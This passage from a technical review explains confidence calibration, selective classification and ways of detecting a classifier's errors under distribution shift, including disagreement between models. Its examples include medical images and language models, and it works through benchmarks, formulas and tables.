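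Not all newer networks are overconfident like those of 2017. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image classifiers with three more recent ones on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. The recent ones were underconfident on familiar pictures. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 0.094, which temperature scaling lowered to 0.016. Under distribution shift, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy, which partly cancelled the underconfidence and improved the recent networks' calibration. A temperature fitted on familiar pictures removes the underconfidence beforehand, which probably explains why it could worsen calibration under shift. For the network EVA, temperature scaling increased the ECE by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two most severe levels of corruption.

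Hekler and colleagues also fine-tuned recent networks on medical images. When they corrupted pictures of skin lesions, calibration got worse as accuracy fell, as it had in older networks. So good calibration on web photographs may not carry over to a hospital. For language models, *CALIBER* (2026) presents a way to calibrate confidence before and after reasoning, but reports that calibration remains difficult on questions unlike those used in training.

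### Comparing the scores on real errors

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the softmax score, but for years they tested them in ways that made comparison difficult. Jaeger and colleagues objected particularly to judging methods by AUROC alone, because a method that changes the classifier's training also changes which errors it makes. Suppose a new training method makes the classifier also mislabel the 65% photograph in the table. Accuracy falls from 70% to 60%, yet the AUROC rises from 0.71 to 0.83 because the extra error is easy to detect. AURC rises from 0.187 to 0.208, correctly showing that the classifier is worse. In tests of methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, the flaw was different. A method received credit for flagging an unusual picture even if the classifier had labelled it correctly, and for passing a familiar picture that the classifier had mislabelled.

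Their own benchmark used AURC and six collections of images, including animals photographed by camera traps, tissue slides and house numbers. It covered ordinary test images, artificial corruptions, unfamiliar variants of known classes, and entirely new classes. They compared the softmax score with several kinds of alternative:

- scores that the network learns during training or that an additional network learns afterwards;
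- Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network 50 times with random units switched off and averages the outputs;
- the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training classes, allowing for their spread.

No alternative consistently beat the softmax. Except on new classes, either the plain softmax score or its average under Monte Carlo dropout was always the best or close to it. On a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network, the Mahalanobis distance did better than the plain score on digits held out of training (0.124 against 0.147). It did much worse on unfamiliar variants of known classes, which are closer to the beach cow (0.159 against 0.105 in one collection). Dropout was also unreliable. It improved many results for an older type of network, but it raised the vision transformer's AURC from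 0.063 to 0.304 on tissue slides from a new source.

The softmax score was the best of a weak set of confidence scores. On the tissue slides, the older network's AURC with this score was 0.010 for familiar sources and 0.143 for the new one. Part of this increase reflects lower classifier accuracy rather than worse ranking, but both affect the operator.

In standard 32-bit arithmetic, many very high probabilities round to exactly 1, so the score can no longer rank them. In the benchmark, switching to 64 bits raised the vision transformer's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.86 to 0.95. Temperature scaling before the softmax can also improve the ranking by preventing this rounding.

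### Medical images

In *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (2023), Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, two of them from the same group, repeated the exercise with nine scores on chest X-rays, skin lesions, lung nodules and microscope images of cells. They created shifts by holding out hospitals, data sources, laboratory batches or types of lesion during training. The table gives AURC as a percentage, which can be read as the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over thresholds.

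| Images and shift | Softmax, no shift | Softmax, shifted | Best of nine scores, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new source | 15.3% | 23.1% | 22.1% |
| Skin lesions, new hospital | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Skin lesions, new lesion types | 0.5% | 49.3% | 45.5% |
| Cells, new laboratory batches | 13.3% | 32.4% | 31.8% |
| Lung nodules, new nodule types | 6.7% | 12.1% | 11.5% |

None of the scores reliably prevented silent failures. The worst result was an AURC near 50%, when the classifier labeled skin lesions of a new type as benign or malignant. Its accepted predictions were wrong about as often as random guesses would be. A hospital that had tested the classifier only on familiar lesions would have measured an AURC of 0.5%.

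Choosing the best score for each situation would not have solved this, as the last column shows, and an operator could not have known which score to choose. One learned score was the best for skin images from one hospital but did poorly on those from another. Monte Carlo dropout worsened results on darkened X-rays and improved them on brightened ones. Bungert and colleagues concluded that the systems were not reliable enough for clinical use, which is a judgement about acceptable risk. Their AURC figures do not separate errors that a better score could have caught from those due to a poor classifier.

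### What confidence leaves out

Confidence may still leave out useful information because, as Shin and Kim observed, it responds to small changes in a picture's internal representation along only one direction. Write $\phi$ for that representation, a list of 768 numbers in their vision transformer. Adding a small change $\delta$ to it changes the confidence $s$ by approximately

$$\Delta s \approx \nabla s \cdot \delta$$

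where $\nabla s$ points in the direction in which confidence rises fastest. A change at right angles to $\nabla s$ has almost no effect, just as a hiker who walks straight across a slope neither climbs nor descends. In a space of 768 dimensions, 767 independent directions are at right angles to any given one. The direction of fastest rise differs from picture to picture, however, so confidence does not ignore the same 767 directions every time. Nor does the geometry show that the ignored directions contain anything useful about errors.

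The obvious way to find out is to measure how far $\phi$ lies from the training examples. On the vision transformer this worked badly. The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.42 under distribution shift, worse than guessing, compared with 0.85 for confidence. Shin and Kim's explanation is that such distances mainly reflect the differences between classes, which the last layer already uses to compute confidence. Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the largest patterns of variation before measuring the distance:

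1. Take the training pictures that the network classifies correctly and find the 512 directions in which their lists $\phi$ vary most. Discard those directions, which leaves a residual of 256 dimensions for each picture.
2. For a new picture, find the predicted class and measure the distance from the picture's residual to the hundredth-nearest residual among the stored pictures of that class. A large distance means that the picture is unusual for its predicted class.
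3. Convert the distance to a number $s_r$ between 0 and 1, the share of correctly classified validation pictures that have a larger distance. Convert confidence in a similar way to $s_m$, which is low when most correct predictions have higher confidence.
4. Combine the two numbers as $S = w \ln s_m + (1-w)\ln s_r$, and choose the weight $w$ that best separates errors from correct predictions on ordinary validation pictures.

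Suppose the beach cow has $s_m=0.8$ but looks very odd for a camel, with $s_r=0.01$, while a typical camel has lower confidence, with $s_m=0.6$ and $s_r=0.5$. If $w=0.7$, the cow scores −1.54 and the camel −0.57, so the operator would reject the cow first. If $w=0.95$, the cow scores −0.44 and the camel −0.52, so the error still ranks above the correct prediction. The best weight for the vision transformer was 0.95, so distance could make only a small difference.

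Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 conditions each. Seventy-five were artificial corruptions of ImageNet pictures. The other two were ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of objects, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. The earlier count of 382 out of 385 uses excess AURC. By AUROC, which the table reports, CANARY matched or improved on confidence in 379 cases, and its largest loss was 0.0002.

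| Network | Weight on confidence | All conditions: confidence | All conditions: CANARY | ImageNet-A: confidence | ImageNet-A: CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | 0.95 | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.684 | 0.687 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.95 | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.554 | 0.556 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.80 | 0.853 | 0.858 | 0.698 | 0.712 |
| Swin-B | 0.80 | 0.830 | 0.838 | 0.669 | 0.680 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.70 | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.624 | 0.640 |

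The gains are less impressive than the count of 382 suggests. Most of the 385 conditions use damaged versions of the same photographs, so they amount to far fewer than 385 independent tests. On ImageNet-A, ResNet-50's errors remained almost indistinguishable from its correct predictions, although this test is unusually hard for ResNet-50 because its images were selected using that network's mistakes. The largest improvements came where confidence had been a poor guide to errors. For example, EfficientNet-B4's AUROC on ImageNet-R rose from 0.813 to 0.841.

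CANARY's main advantage is that adding it almost never does harm. Some competing scores did better in particular cases but much worse in others. CANARY also needs no retraining and adds only about 50 microseconds per picture. The comparison also updates the 2022 benchmark. On the vision transformer, none of the 18 other alternatives had a higher average AUROC than plain confidence.

### Typical examples of the wrong class

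CANARY can expose an error only if the picture looks unusual for its predicted class, a limitation that Shin and Kim acknowledge. The beach cow does not look unusual if the background model's internal representation describes only the ground.

Bungert and colleagues found errors of this kind in skin images from a New York cancer centre that they had held out of training. On a map of the classifier's internal representations, some malignant lesions lay deep inside the benign cluster. They were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data, and the classifier confidently labelled some of them benign. The map compresses the representations into three dimensions, so its distances are only approximate. Most of the silent failures, however, lay near the border between the clusters, where a better score might detect them.

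Another malignant lesion lay deep in the benign cluster even though it came from a familiar source. Bungert and colleagues suspected that either its type was too rare in the training data or its label was wrong. We can't tell which from the classifier's score, because we would expect a high score for "benign" in both cases.

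## What does disagreement between models prove?

If a classifier confidently labels a malignant lesion benign, its score won't reveal the error, but a second classifier may label the lesion differently. If the lesion has one correct label and the two classifiers return different ones, at least one of them is wrong. An operator can conclude this without knowing anything about skin or how the classifiers work. Agreement doesn't prove that either classifier is right, because both may have made the same mistake. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a logic of evaluation on this asymmetry. Two experts who differ on any answer in a test cannot both have a perfect score, while two who give identical answers could share any score from zero to 100%.

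The same is true of larger ensembles. If ten members split seven to three, at least three are wrong, but the seven could be wrong instead, or all ten if there are more than two classes. Classifiers that detect different things can also contradict each other, for example when a cow detector and a camel detector both give a positive result for a photograph of a single animal. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, use such contradictions to estimate accuracy. They also assume that classifiers are more likely to be correct when they agree, which they call an intuition. This is often reasonable, but it depends on how the classifiers' errors overlap.

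### From disagreements to error rates

Suppose two models label the same inputs, each of which has one correct label. An input on which exactly one model is wrong adds one error to their combined total and one disagreement. If both are wrong with different labels, that adds two errors and one disagreement. A shared error adds two errors and no disagreement. Dividing by the number of inputs gives

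$$e_1 + e_2 = d + w + 2s$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the models' error rates, $d$ is the disagreement rate, $w$ is the share of inputs on which both are wrong with different labels, and $s$ is the share of shared errors. Since $w$ and $s$ cannot be negative, the two error rates add up to at least $d$, so at least one of them is $d/2$ or more. The other could be zero.

With two classes there is only one wrong label for each input, so $w$ is zero and the mean error rate is $d/2+s$. Here are two possible results for 1,000 inputs:

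| | Few shared errors | Many shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 900 | 740 |
| Exactly one wrong | 60 | 60 |
| Both wrong | 40 | 200 |
| Disagreement rate | 6% | 6% |
| Mean error rate | 7% | 23% |

An operator without labels sees 60 disagreements in both cases. These prove that at least one model is wrong on 3% or more of the inputs, but they give no useful upper limit on the error.

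Two models with the same error rate can disagree at any rate from zero to twice that error rate, as Jiang and Baek (2022) point out in *Assessing generalization of SGD via disagreement*. When they trained deep networks twice with different random seeds, however, the disagreement rate was very close to the test error. With two classes, that would mean each network shared about half of its errors with the other. This overlap was observed in those networks, and an operator cannot assume that it holds for other models or inputs.

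The floor rises slightly if both models come from the same training procedure, applied to independent random samples of data. Let $e_x$ be the chance that a newly trained model mislabels input $x$. With two classes, two such models disagree on $x$ with probability $2e_x(1-e_x)$, and both are wrong with probability $e_x^2$. By averaging over inputs, Madani, Pennock and Flake, in *Co-Validation*, showed that the procedure's average error $e$ satisfies

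$$e \ge \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

A disagreement rate of 6% gives a floor of 3.1% instead of 3%, and a rate of 40% gives 28% instead of 20%. The true error can still be higher. A procedure that always produces a model with the same constant output has no disagreement, however bad the model is. In tests on text and other data, Madani and colleagues' disagreement-based estimate was below the true error on every dataset when the training examples were a random sample, though usually not by a very large margin.

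### What agreement can and cannot show

Even an operator who knew both models' error rates would not know how many errors they shared. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. Independent mistakes would coincide on 0.5% of inputs, but the overlap could be as high as 5%, and then the weaker model's answers would expose none of the better model's errors. In the paper's experiments, language models judged whether claims were true. After a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

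Agreement between models can prove an error if the models also contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues presented pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without checking the arithmetic. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs both also accept the true one. Those 6 shared errors can be proven without labels. If both models reject the true claim in the other 4 pairs, their answers are consistent and look the same as correct ones. An ordinary image classifier cannot contradict itself in this way on the cow on the beach, because it returns only one label.

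With many classes, the spread of the wrong answers also matters. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) examines answers to versions of a question that differ in form but not in meaning, and its arithmetic applies to the votes of an ensemble too. Suppose we know that no single wrong label ever receives more than half of the wrong votes. If six of ten members return "camel", the answer must be right, because a wrong "camel" would require at least twelve wrong votes. More generally, if no wrong label receives more than $1/L$ of the wrong votes, agreement above $1/L$ proves the leading answer correct. With two classes, all wrong votes go to the same label, so $L$ is 1 and even unanimity proves nothing. The same is true with a thousand classes if every member classifies animals by the ground they stand on, because the wrong votes may then all go to one label. Measuring how concentrated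 the errors are generally takes labelled examples, which the operator may not have for the inputs that matter.

### Rules that fit the same data

The usual explanation for why models disagree where they are likely to be wrong is that the training data constrain their answers near the examples but leave the models largely free elsewhere. According to Google PAIR, separately trained models give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, even though each may be overconfident. Consistent with this, D'Amour's copies of ResNet-50 disagreed much more often on unusual photographs than on ordinary ones.

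The version space is the set of all rules, within a chosen family, that label every training example correctly. In the cows and camels example, it contains both the animal rule and the ground rule. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) uses a simpler family in which each rule is a threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. We can think of the scale as a tomato's redness, where each rule labels a tomato ripe if its redness reaches the threshold. If the reddest unripe tomato in the training data scores 0.4 and the least red ripe one scores 0.7, the version space contains every threshold between these values.

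All of these rules agree on a tomato at 0.2 or 0.9. At 0.5, a third of them return "ripe" and two-thirds "unripe", so two rules drawn at random disagree with probability $2\times\frac13\times\frac23$, or 44%. If tomatoes are spread evenly over the scale, two randomly drawn rules disagree on 10% of tomatoes on average.

If the true threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the gap, it is like another rule drawn at random. A random rule then differs from the truth as often as it differs from a second random rule, so its error rate is also 10%. Freund and colleagues use this equality in their proofs. With two classes, the equality implies that half of each rule's errors are shared even in this ideal case, so disagreement with a second member would expose only the other half.

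In *Query by Committee* (1992), Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed using disagreement to choose which examples people should label. They train an even number of committee members on the same data, find an input that splits them evenly, ask for its label and train again. Each label rules out roughly half of the version space. For the tomatoes, a label at 0.55 would shrink the gap from 0.3 to 0.15, and ten halvings would shrink it to 0.0003. If the tomatoes are chosen at random instead, progress slows down because most of them fall outside the gap, where the answer is already known.

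Freund and colleagues analysed a version with two members. It discards every example on which the members agree, requests a label when they differ, and stops after a long enough run of agreements. An operator could make the same comparison after release, because when two rules that both fit the training data disagree on an input, such as the beach cow, the training data did not determine that input's label.

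### Answering only when every rule agrees

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) turned this into a strict rule for abstaining. The classifier answers only if every rule in the version space gives the same label. If the true rule is in the version space, each answer matches it, so the classifier never makes an error. It would label a tomato at 0.2 and abstain on one at 0.5, and it would abstain on the beach cow no matter how confident the background model was.

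No other method that guarantees zero error can answer more often. Suppose another method answers an input on which two rules that fit the training data differ. Either rule could be the true one, and the answer would be wrong under at least one of them.

The guarantee can require many abstentions. The classifier abstains on 30% of the tomatoes, although a random rule would mislabel only 10% of them. For a finite family of $N$ rules and $m$ training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

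$$\text{coverage} \ge 1-\frac{1}{m}\left(N\ln 2+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

With 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this guarantees a coverage of 93% for 100 rules, 30% for 1,000 rules and nothing for 2,000. Coverage may be much higher on particular problems, but the bound is close to the best possible for the worst case. For infinite families of rules, there may be no useful bound. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution of inputs on which linear classifiers, which separate two classes by a straight line or plane, would have to abstain on every input, however many examples they had. Neural networks form a far richer family than linear classifiers.

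The coverage bound assumes that training examples and later inputs come independently from the same distribution. The guarantee of zero error needs only correct training labels and a model family that contains the true rule, so it still holds under distribution shift, which makes the method attractive in that setting. Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, emphasise that an adversary who chooses the inputs can only make such a system abstain more often.

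Their system translates questions into database queries. It can work out the translation of "area of Ohio" from those of "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", because every mapping that fits those three gives the same translation of the fourth. The mappings are linear, so the system can check whether all those that fit the examples agree on a question by comparing just two suitably random ones. If any two differ on the question, the random pair will also differ on it with probability one.

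Khani and colleagues tested the system on GeoQuery, a set of 880 questions about US geography, holding back 280 for testing. The system made no errors in the answers it gave and produced complete translations for 59% of the test questions. The best system at the time reached 91.1% but made some errors. The linear family did not quite fit the real questions, so the theorem did not guarantee that the system would make no errors on GeoQuery.

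### Why a few networks give no such guarantee

Rules can all agree on a wrong answer if the true rule is missing from the family. If a network receives only a patch of ground from each photograph, none of the rules it can learn uses the animal, and all of them may return "camel" for the beach cow. A mislabelled training example can have the same effect by excluding the true rule from the version space. Khani and colleagues' method can tolerate labelling mistakes, if their maximum number is known, by keeping every mapping that fits the data closely enough, but the mappings in this larger set agree on fewer inputs.

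A handful of trained networks is also a very small sample of the version space. Suppose 10% of training runs produce a network that uses the animal, and the rest produce networks that use the ground. Five independently trained members would all return "camel" for the beach cow with probability $0.9^5$, or 59%. If only 1% of runs produced a network that uses the animal, the probability would be 95%, and an operator would need about 300 members for a 95% chance of including one such network. Training does not sample the version space evenly and may favour the same shortcut every time.

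Khani's comparison of two mappings does not solve this problem for classifiers. It checks whether two lists of real numbers are exactly equal, and two random mappings almost never match this way. Two classifiers that choose between "cow" and "camel" can easily give the same label by chance, or because both rely on the ground in the image.

Finally, when a question has no single correct label, disagreement between two models doesn't prove that either is wrong. In MT-Bench, where people judge which of two chatbot answers is better, human experts agree only about 80% of the time. If every comparison had a right answer, at least one of two experts who differed on 20% of them would have to be wrong on 10% or more. But as Corrada-Emmanuel notes, logic alone cannot establish that a correct answer key exists. Two models that prefer different chatbot answers may both have made a defensible choice,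 just as two classifiers can return "cow" and "camel" for a photograph that contains both animals.

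## How well does disagreement catch failures in practice?

Operators compare models for two purposes. One is to find individual predictions that a person should check, such as "camel" for a cow on a beach. The other is to notice, before anyone has labelled the new inputs, that a model has become less accurate on a batch of them, such as the first week of X-rays from a new scanner. A method can work well for one purpose and badly for the other.

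### Two sources of doubt in an ensemble

Most ensembles of neural networks are deep ensembles. To make one, engineers train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples, and average the members' class probabilities. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) describes them as a gold standard in safety-critical settings, because their probabilities are less overconfident on unfamiliar inputs than those of other methods.

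The usual measure of doubt in a set of probabilities is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

With two classes, the entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 when the split is 50/50. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction $\bar p$ has two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + D$$

The first part is the average doubt of the $M$ members taken one at a time. The second, $D$, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the extra doubt that arises because the members report different probabilities. Divergence is a graded relative of disagreement, since it depends on the members' probabilities and not only on their labels. Here are some possible outputs from two members that classify an animal as a cow or a camel:

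| Member 1: camel | Member 2: camel | Average | Entropy of the average | Average doubt | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2% | 98% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 45% | 55% | 50% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 99% | 89.5% | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The averaged prediction is the same in the second and third rows, but for different reasons. In the second, both members are unsure, perhaps because the photograph is blurred. In the third, both are sure and one is wrong, as happens when the animal model and the background model both classify the beach cow. If both members rely on the ground, the beach cow belongs in the first row, where neither entropy nor divergence would reveal the error.

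### A second model as a check

*Arguing Machines* (Fridman, Ding and colleagues, 2017) used a second model only to check the first, and a person decided whenever the two disagreed. In the paper's image test, the main model was ResNet-50, and VGG-16, an older network trained on the same ImageNet pictures, checked it. The two gave different labels to 11,645 of 50,000 test pictures (23.3%). The table shows the error rate under four arrangements, assuming that a person always labels a picture correctly.

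| Arrangement | Error rate |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 alone | 25.2% |
| Average of both networks | 24.4% |
| Person checks a random 23.3% of pictures | 19.3% |
| Person checks the disagreements | 10.7% |

Having a person check the pictures on which the two networks disagreed removed more than half of the errors, while averaging the networks barely helped. ResNet-50 was wrong on 62% of the pictures that the person checked. The remaining error rate of 10.7% came from errors the two networks shared, which make up 42% of ResNet-50's mistakes.

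Random selection is a weak baseline, however. An operator could instead do without the second network and have a person check the 23.3% of pictures on which ResNet-50 was least confident. Fridman and colleagues did not make this comparison because they treated ResNet-50 as a black box that returns only its answer.

They also tried the idea on the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that keeps a car in its lane. They wanted to predict disengagements, the moments when Autopilot gave up control or the driver took it back. They trained a network to predict steering angles from video, using 420 hours of driving under Autopilot in 16 cars, which included 6,500 disengagements. They added up the differences between the network's steering angle and Autopilot's over one second, and raised an alarm if the total passed a threshold. The alarm correctly classified 90.4% of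 one-second windows as belonging to a disengagement or to ordinary driving.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the team sampled equal numbers of the two kinds of window. The periods they counted around disengagements, each running from five seconds before to one second after, make up less than 3% of the 420 hours. If the alarm were wrong on 9.6% of both kinds of window, about four in five alarms on the road would be false. Drivers also take over for reasons other than an Autopilot error. The second network learned from Autopilot's steering, so it may well have learned to repeat Autopilot's regular mistakes. The team also drove a car with the system installed through evening rush hour, where it seemed to give useful warnings, but this was only a demonstration.

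### A language model reads another's answer

With language models, the second model can assess an answer without writing one of its own. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. It can also compute these probabilities for text that another model has written. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used this to look for wrong answers. In one of their examples, the first model is asked when the United States entered the Second World War and answers "1942", and the second model gives that token a low probability.

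Their main score is cross-model perplexity (CMP):

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the second model gives to the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.9, its CMP is 1.1. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02, it is 10. A related score, cross-model entropy (CME), averages the entropy of the second model's predictions at the same positions. It measures how unsure the second model was about the next token, whichever token the first model had written.

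Gorbett and Jana formed pairs from seven small open models, with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, so that the second model in each pair was at least as accurate as the first. They tested the pairs on multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU), trivia questions with and without a supporting text (TriviaQA), and school mathematics problems (GSM8K), and used AUROC to measure how well each score separated wrong answers from correct ones.

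Over all the pairs, CMP's mean AUROC on MMLU was 0.727, compared with 0.595 for the entropy of the first model's own predictions. The gain was much smaller on GSM8K, where the figures were 0.623 and 0.584. On TriviaQA with a supporting text, CME was only slightly better than the first model's entropy (0.743 against 0.732). Without the text, the first model's entropy was the best of these scores, at 0.779.

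Gorbett and Jana also tested a simpler method, in which both models answer the question and their answers are checked for a match. The next table covers the pairs in which the second model's accuracy exceeded the first's by more than five percentage points. The last row shows semantic entropy, a single-model method that samples ten answers from the first model and measures how much their meanings vary.

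| Method | MMLU | TriviaQA, with text | TriviaQA, no text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| CME | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Ask the second model if the answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Compare the two models' answers | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Comparing answers beat both reading scores on every task, by a wide margin on GSM8K. One likely reason is that a model that has just read a faulty calculation may assign a fairly high probability to the wrong result, whereas a model that solves the problem itself may avoid the error. Reading takes less compute, though, because the second model processes the whole answer in one pass instead of generating its own token by token.

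Comparing answers is less useful when the second model is much better than the first, because the operator could just use the second model's answer. On GSM8K, one pair consisted of a Llama model with an accuracy of 37% and a Qwen model with an accuracy of 90%. Pairs of similar size are more informative. When Qwen-7B read MMLU answers from OLMo-7B, CMP reached 0.896, while OLMo's own entropy reached 0.503, no better than guessing. Qwen was still 15 points more accurate than OLMo. Across the MMLU pairs, however, CMP worked about as well when the gap in accuracy was small as when it was large. Gorbett and Jana take this as evidence that different training matters more than greater ability.

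This did not hold for trivia. When Qwen-7B read answers from Mistral-7B, which was almost equally accurate on TriviaQA, CMP scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.847. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models of similar ability may lack the same facts. CMP can also penalise a correct answer for unexpected wording. These results may not hold for the much larger models of late 2026.

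### One larger network

An operator who can afford several networks could instead train a single larger one. Abe and colleagues asked whether an ensemble has any advantage in that case. They first tested the usual explanation for disagreement, that the training data constrain the members less on unfamiliar inputs, using a version of the entropy split with a quadratic measure of doubt:

$$U(p) = 1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

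The doubt in the ensemble's average then equals the members' average doubt plus the variance of their probabilities. As expected, the variance was higher on unfamiliar pictures. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and unfamiliar pictures on which the members had the same average doubt, the variance was nearly the same. The variance was higher on unfamiliar pictures because the members' average doubt was higher, so it gave little information beyond that average about whether a picture was unfamiliar.

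They then compared an ensemble of four copies of ResNet-18 with one wider network on CIFAR-10. They used the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so lower scores are better. The ensemble and the wider network had almost the same score, about 0.084 on the ordinary test pictures and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set collected in the same way. Both also improved on a single ResNet-18 on mostly the same pictures. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on the ordinary test and 0.76 on the newer one.

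Abe and colleagues found that they could predict an ensemble's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data, using the relationship they had measured for single networks. This was also true of ensembles that mixed different architectures.

This is good evidence against using a deep ensemble as a special detector of unfamiliar inputs, but weaker evidence against checking one model with another. Abe and colleagues measured the average quality of probabilities, not how many of a deployed model's errors a second model would expose. Also, an operator who has bought a classifier and cannot replace it with a larger network can still use a second model to check its answers. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve predictions, since training one network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

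### Ranking by divergence alone

Suppose reviewers have time to check only 10% of an ensemble's predictions. They could start with those with the highest entropy or those with the highest divergence. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) compares these orderings. Its motivation is detecting faked videos, but all its results come from simulations rather than tests of trained detectors.

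In each simulated case, the correct answer $y$ is −1 or +1, and member $m$ returns the logit

$$a_m = y\mu + u + \varepsilon_m$$

The term $y\mu$ pushes every member towards the correct answer. The random number $u$ is the same for all members and represents ambiguity in the input. The noise $\varepsilon_m$ differs from member to member. In the 40% of cases that are shifted, it is up to six times as large as in the rest. The ensemble averages the members' probabilities and returns the more likely label.

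Bernardino and Aparicio simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members, covering 40 combinations of ensemble size and noise. In every combination, ordering by divergence caught fewer of the ensemble's errors than ordering by entropy, by 13 to 65 percentage points.

The last two rows of the cow-and-camel table show how this can happen. When the members give "camel" 45% and 55%, they return different labels and the ensemble is close to guessing, yet the divergence is only 0.01. When they give it 80% and 99%, both return "camel" and are probably right, but the divergence is 0.08. A reviewer who sorts by divergence would look at the safer prediction first. Sorting by entropy, which already includes the divergence, puts the two in the right order.

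Adding more members does not solve the problem. For a similar ensemble that averages logits, Bernardino and Aparicio proved a limit on how much the chance of error can differ between ordinary and shifted cases whose average logits are equally strong. With their standard settings and noise three times as large in shifted cases, the limit is about 22 percentage points for 3 members and 1.3 for 50. A large ensemble shows very clearly which cases are noisy, but averaging cancels most of that noise, so knowing which cases are noisy does little to help predict whether the ensemble is wrong.

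The simulations leave out the case where comparing models is most attractive, when one member is confident because of the animal and another because of the ground. In the simulations, a shift only adds independent noise to each member. The study also concerns errors in the ensemble's averaged label, while Fridman and colleagues looked for errors in one model already in use. Still, the results give an operator who averages several models a good reason to rank predictions by total entropy and not by divergence alone.

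### When disagreement equals the error rate

An operator would like to know a model's error rate on a batch of new inputs. The rate at which two models disagree gives only a lower bound on the error rate, but Jiang and Baek proved that, under a certain condition, the two rates should be equal on average for networks trained with different seeds.

Imagine training the same network a great many times. Let $q_k(x)$ be the share of these networks that give input $x$ the label $k$. Two networks picked at random agree on $x$ with probability $\sum_k q_k(x)^2$, and one picked at random is correct with probability $q_y(x)$, where $y$ is the true label. Averaged over inputs, this gives

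$$\text{disagreement} = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[1-\sum_k q_k(x)^2\Bigr] \qquad \text{error} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[1-q_y(x)\bigr]$$

The condition is that the shares are calibrated, meaning that among all inputs to which a share $q$ of the networks gives label $k$, a fraction $q$ must belong to class $k$. A label with share $q_k$ is then correct with probability $q_k$, so the average of $q_y$ equals the average of $\sum_k q_k^2$, and the two rates are the same.

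If 80% of the networks label each photograph in a group "cow" and 20% label it "camel", two random networks disagree on 32% of the photographs ($2\times0.8\times0.2$). This rate doesn't depend on what the photographs show, but a random network's error rate does. The error rate is 32% if 80% of the photographs show cows and the rest show camels, 20% if all of them show cows, and 50% if half do.

The theorem assumes that the networks are calibrated on the new inputs, but checking this takes labels, just as measuring the error rate does. The assumption fails completely for photographs of cows on beaches if every network identifies the animal by the ground. All of them would return "camel", so calibration would require the animals to be camels. A batch of such photographs would have a disagreement rate of zero and an error rate of 100%.

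### Agreement on a line

A later method, agreement-on-the-line, tries to correct for this by comparing disagreement on new data with disagreement on familiar data. It relies on a regularity that Abe and colleagues had used. When the accuracy of many image classifiers on a shifted set of pictures is plotted against their accuracy on familiar ones, the points often lie close to a straight line. Where this happens, the rate at which pairs of models agree often follows nearly the same line. An operator can fit the agreement line without labels from the new data and use it to predict accuracy on that data.

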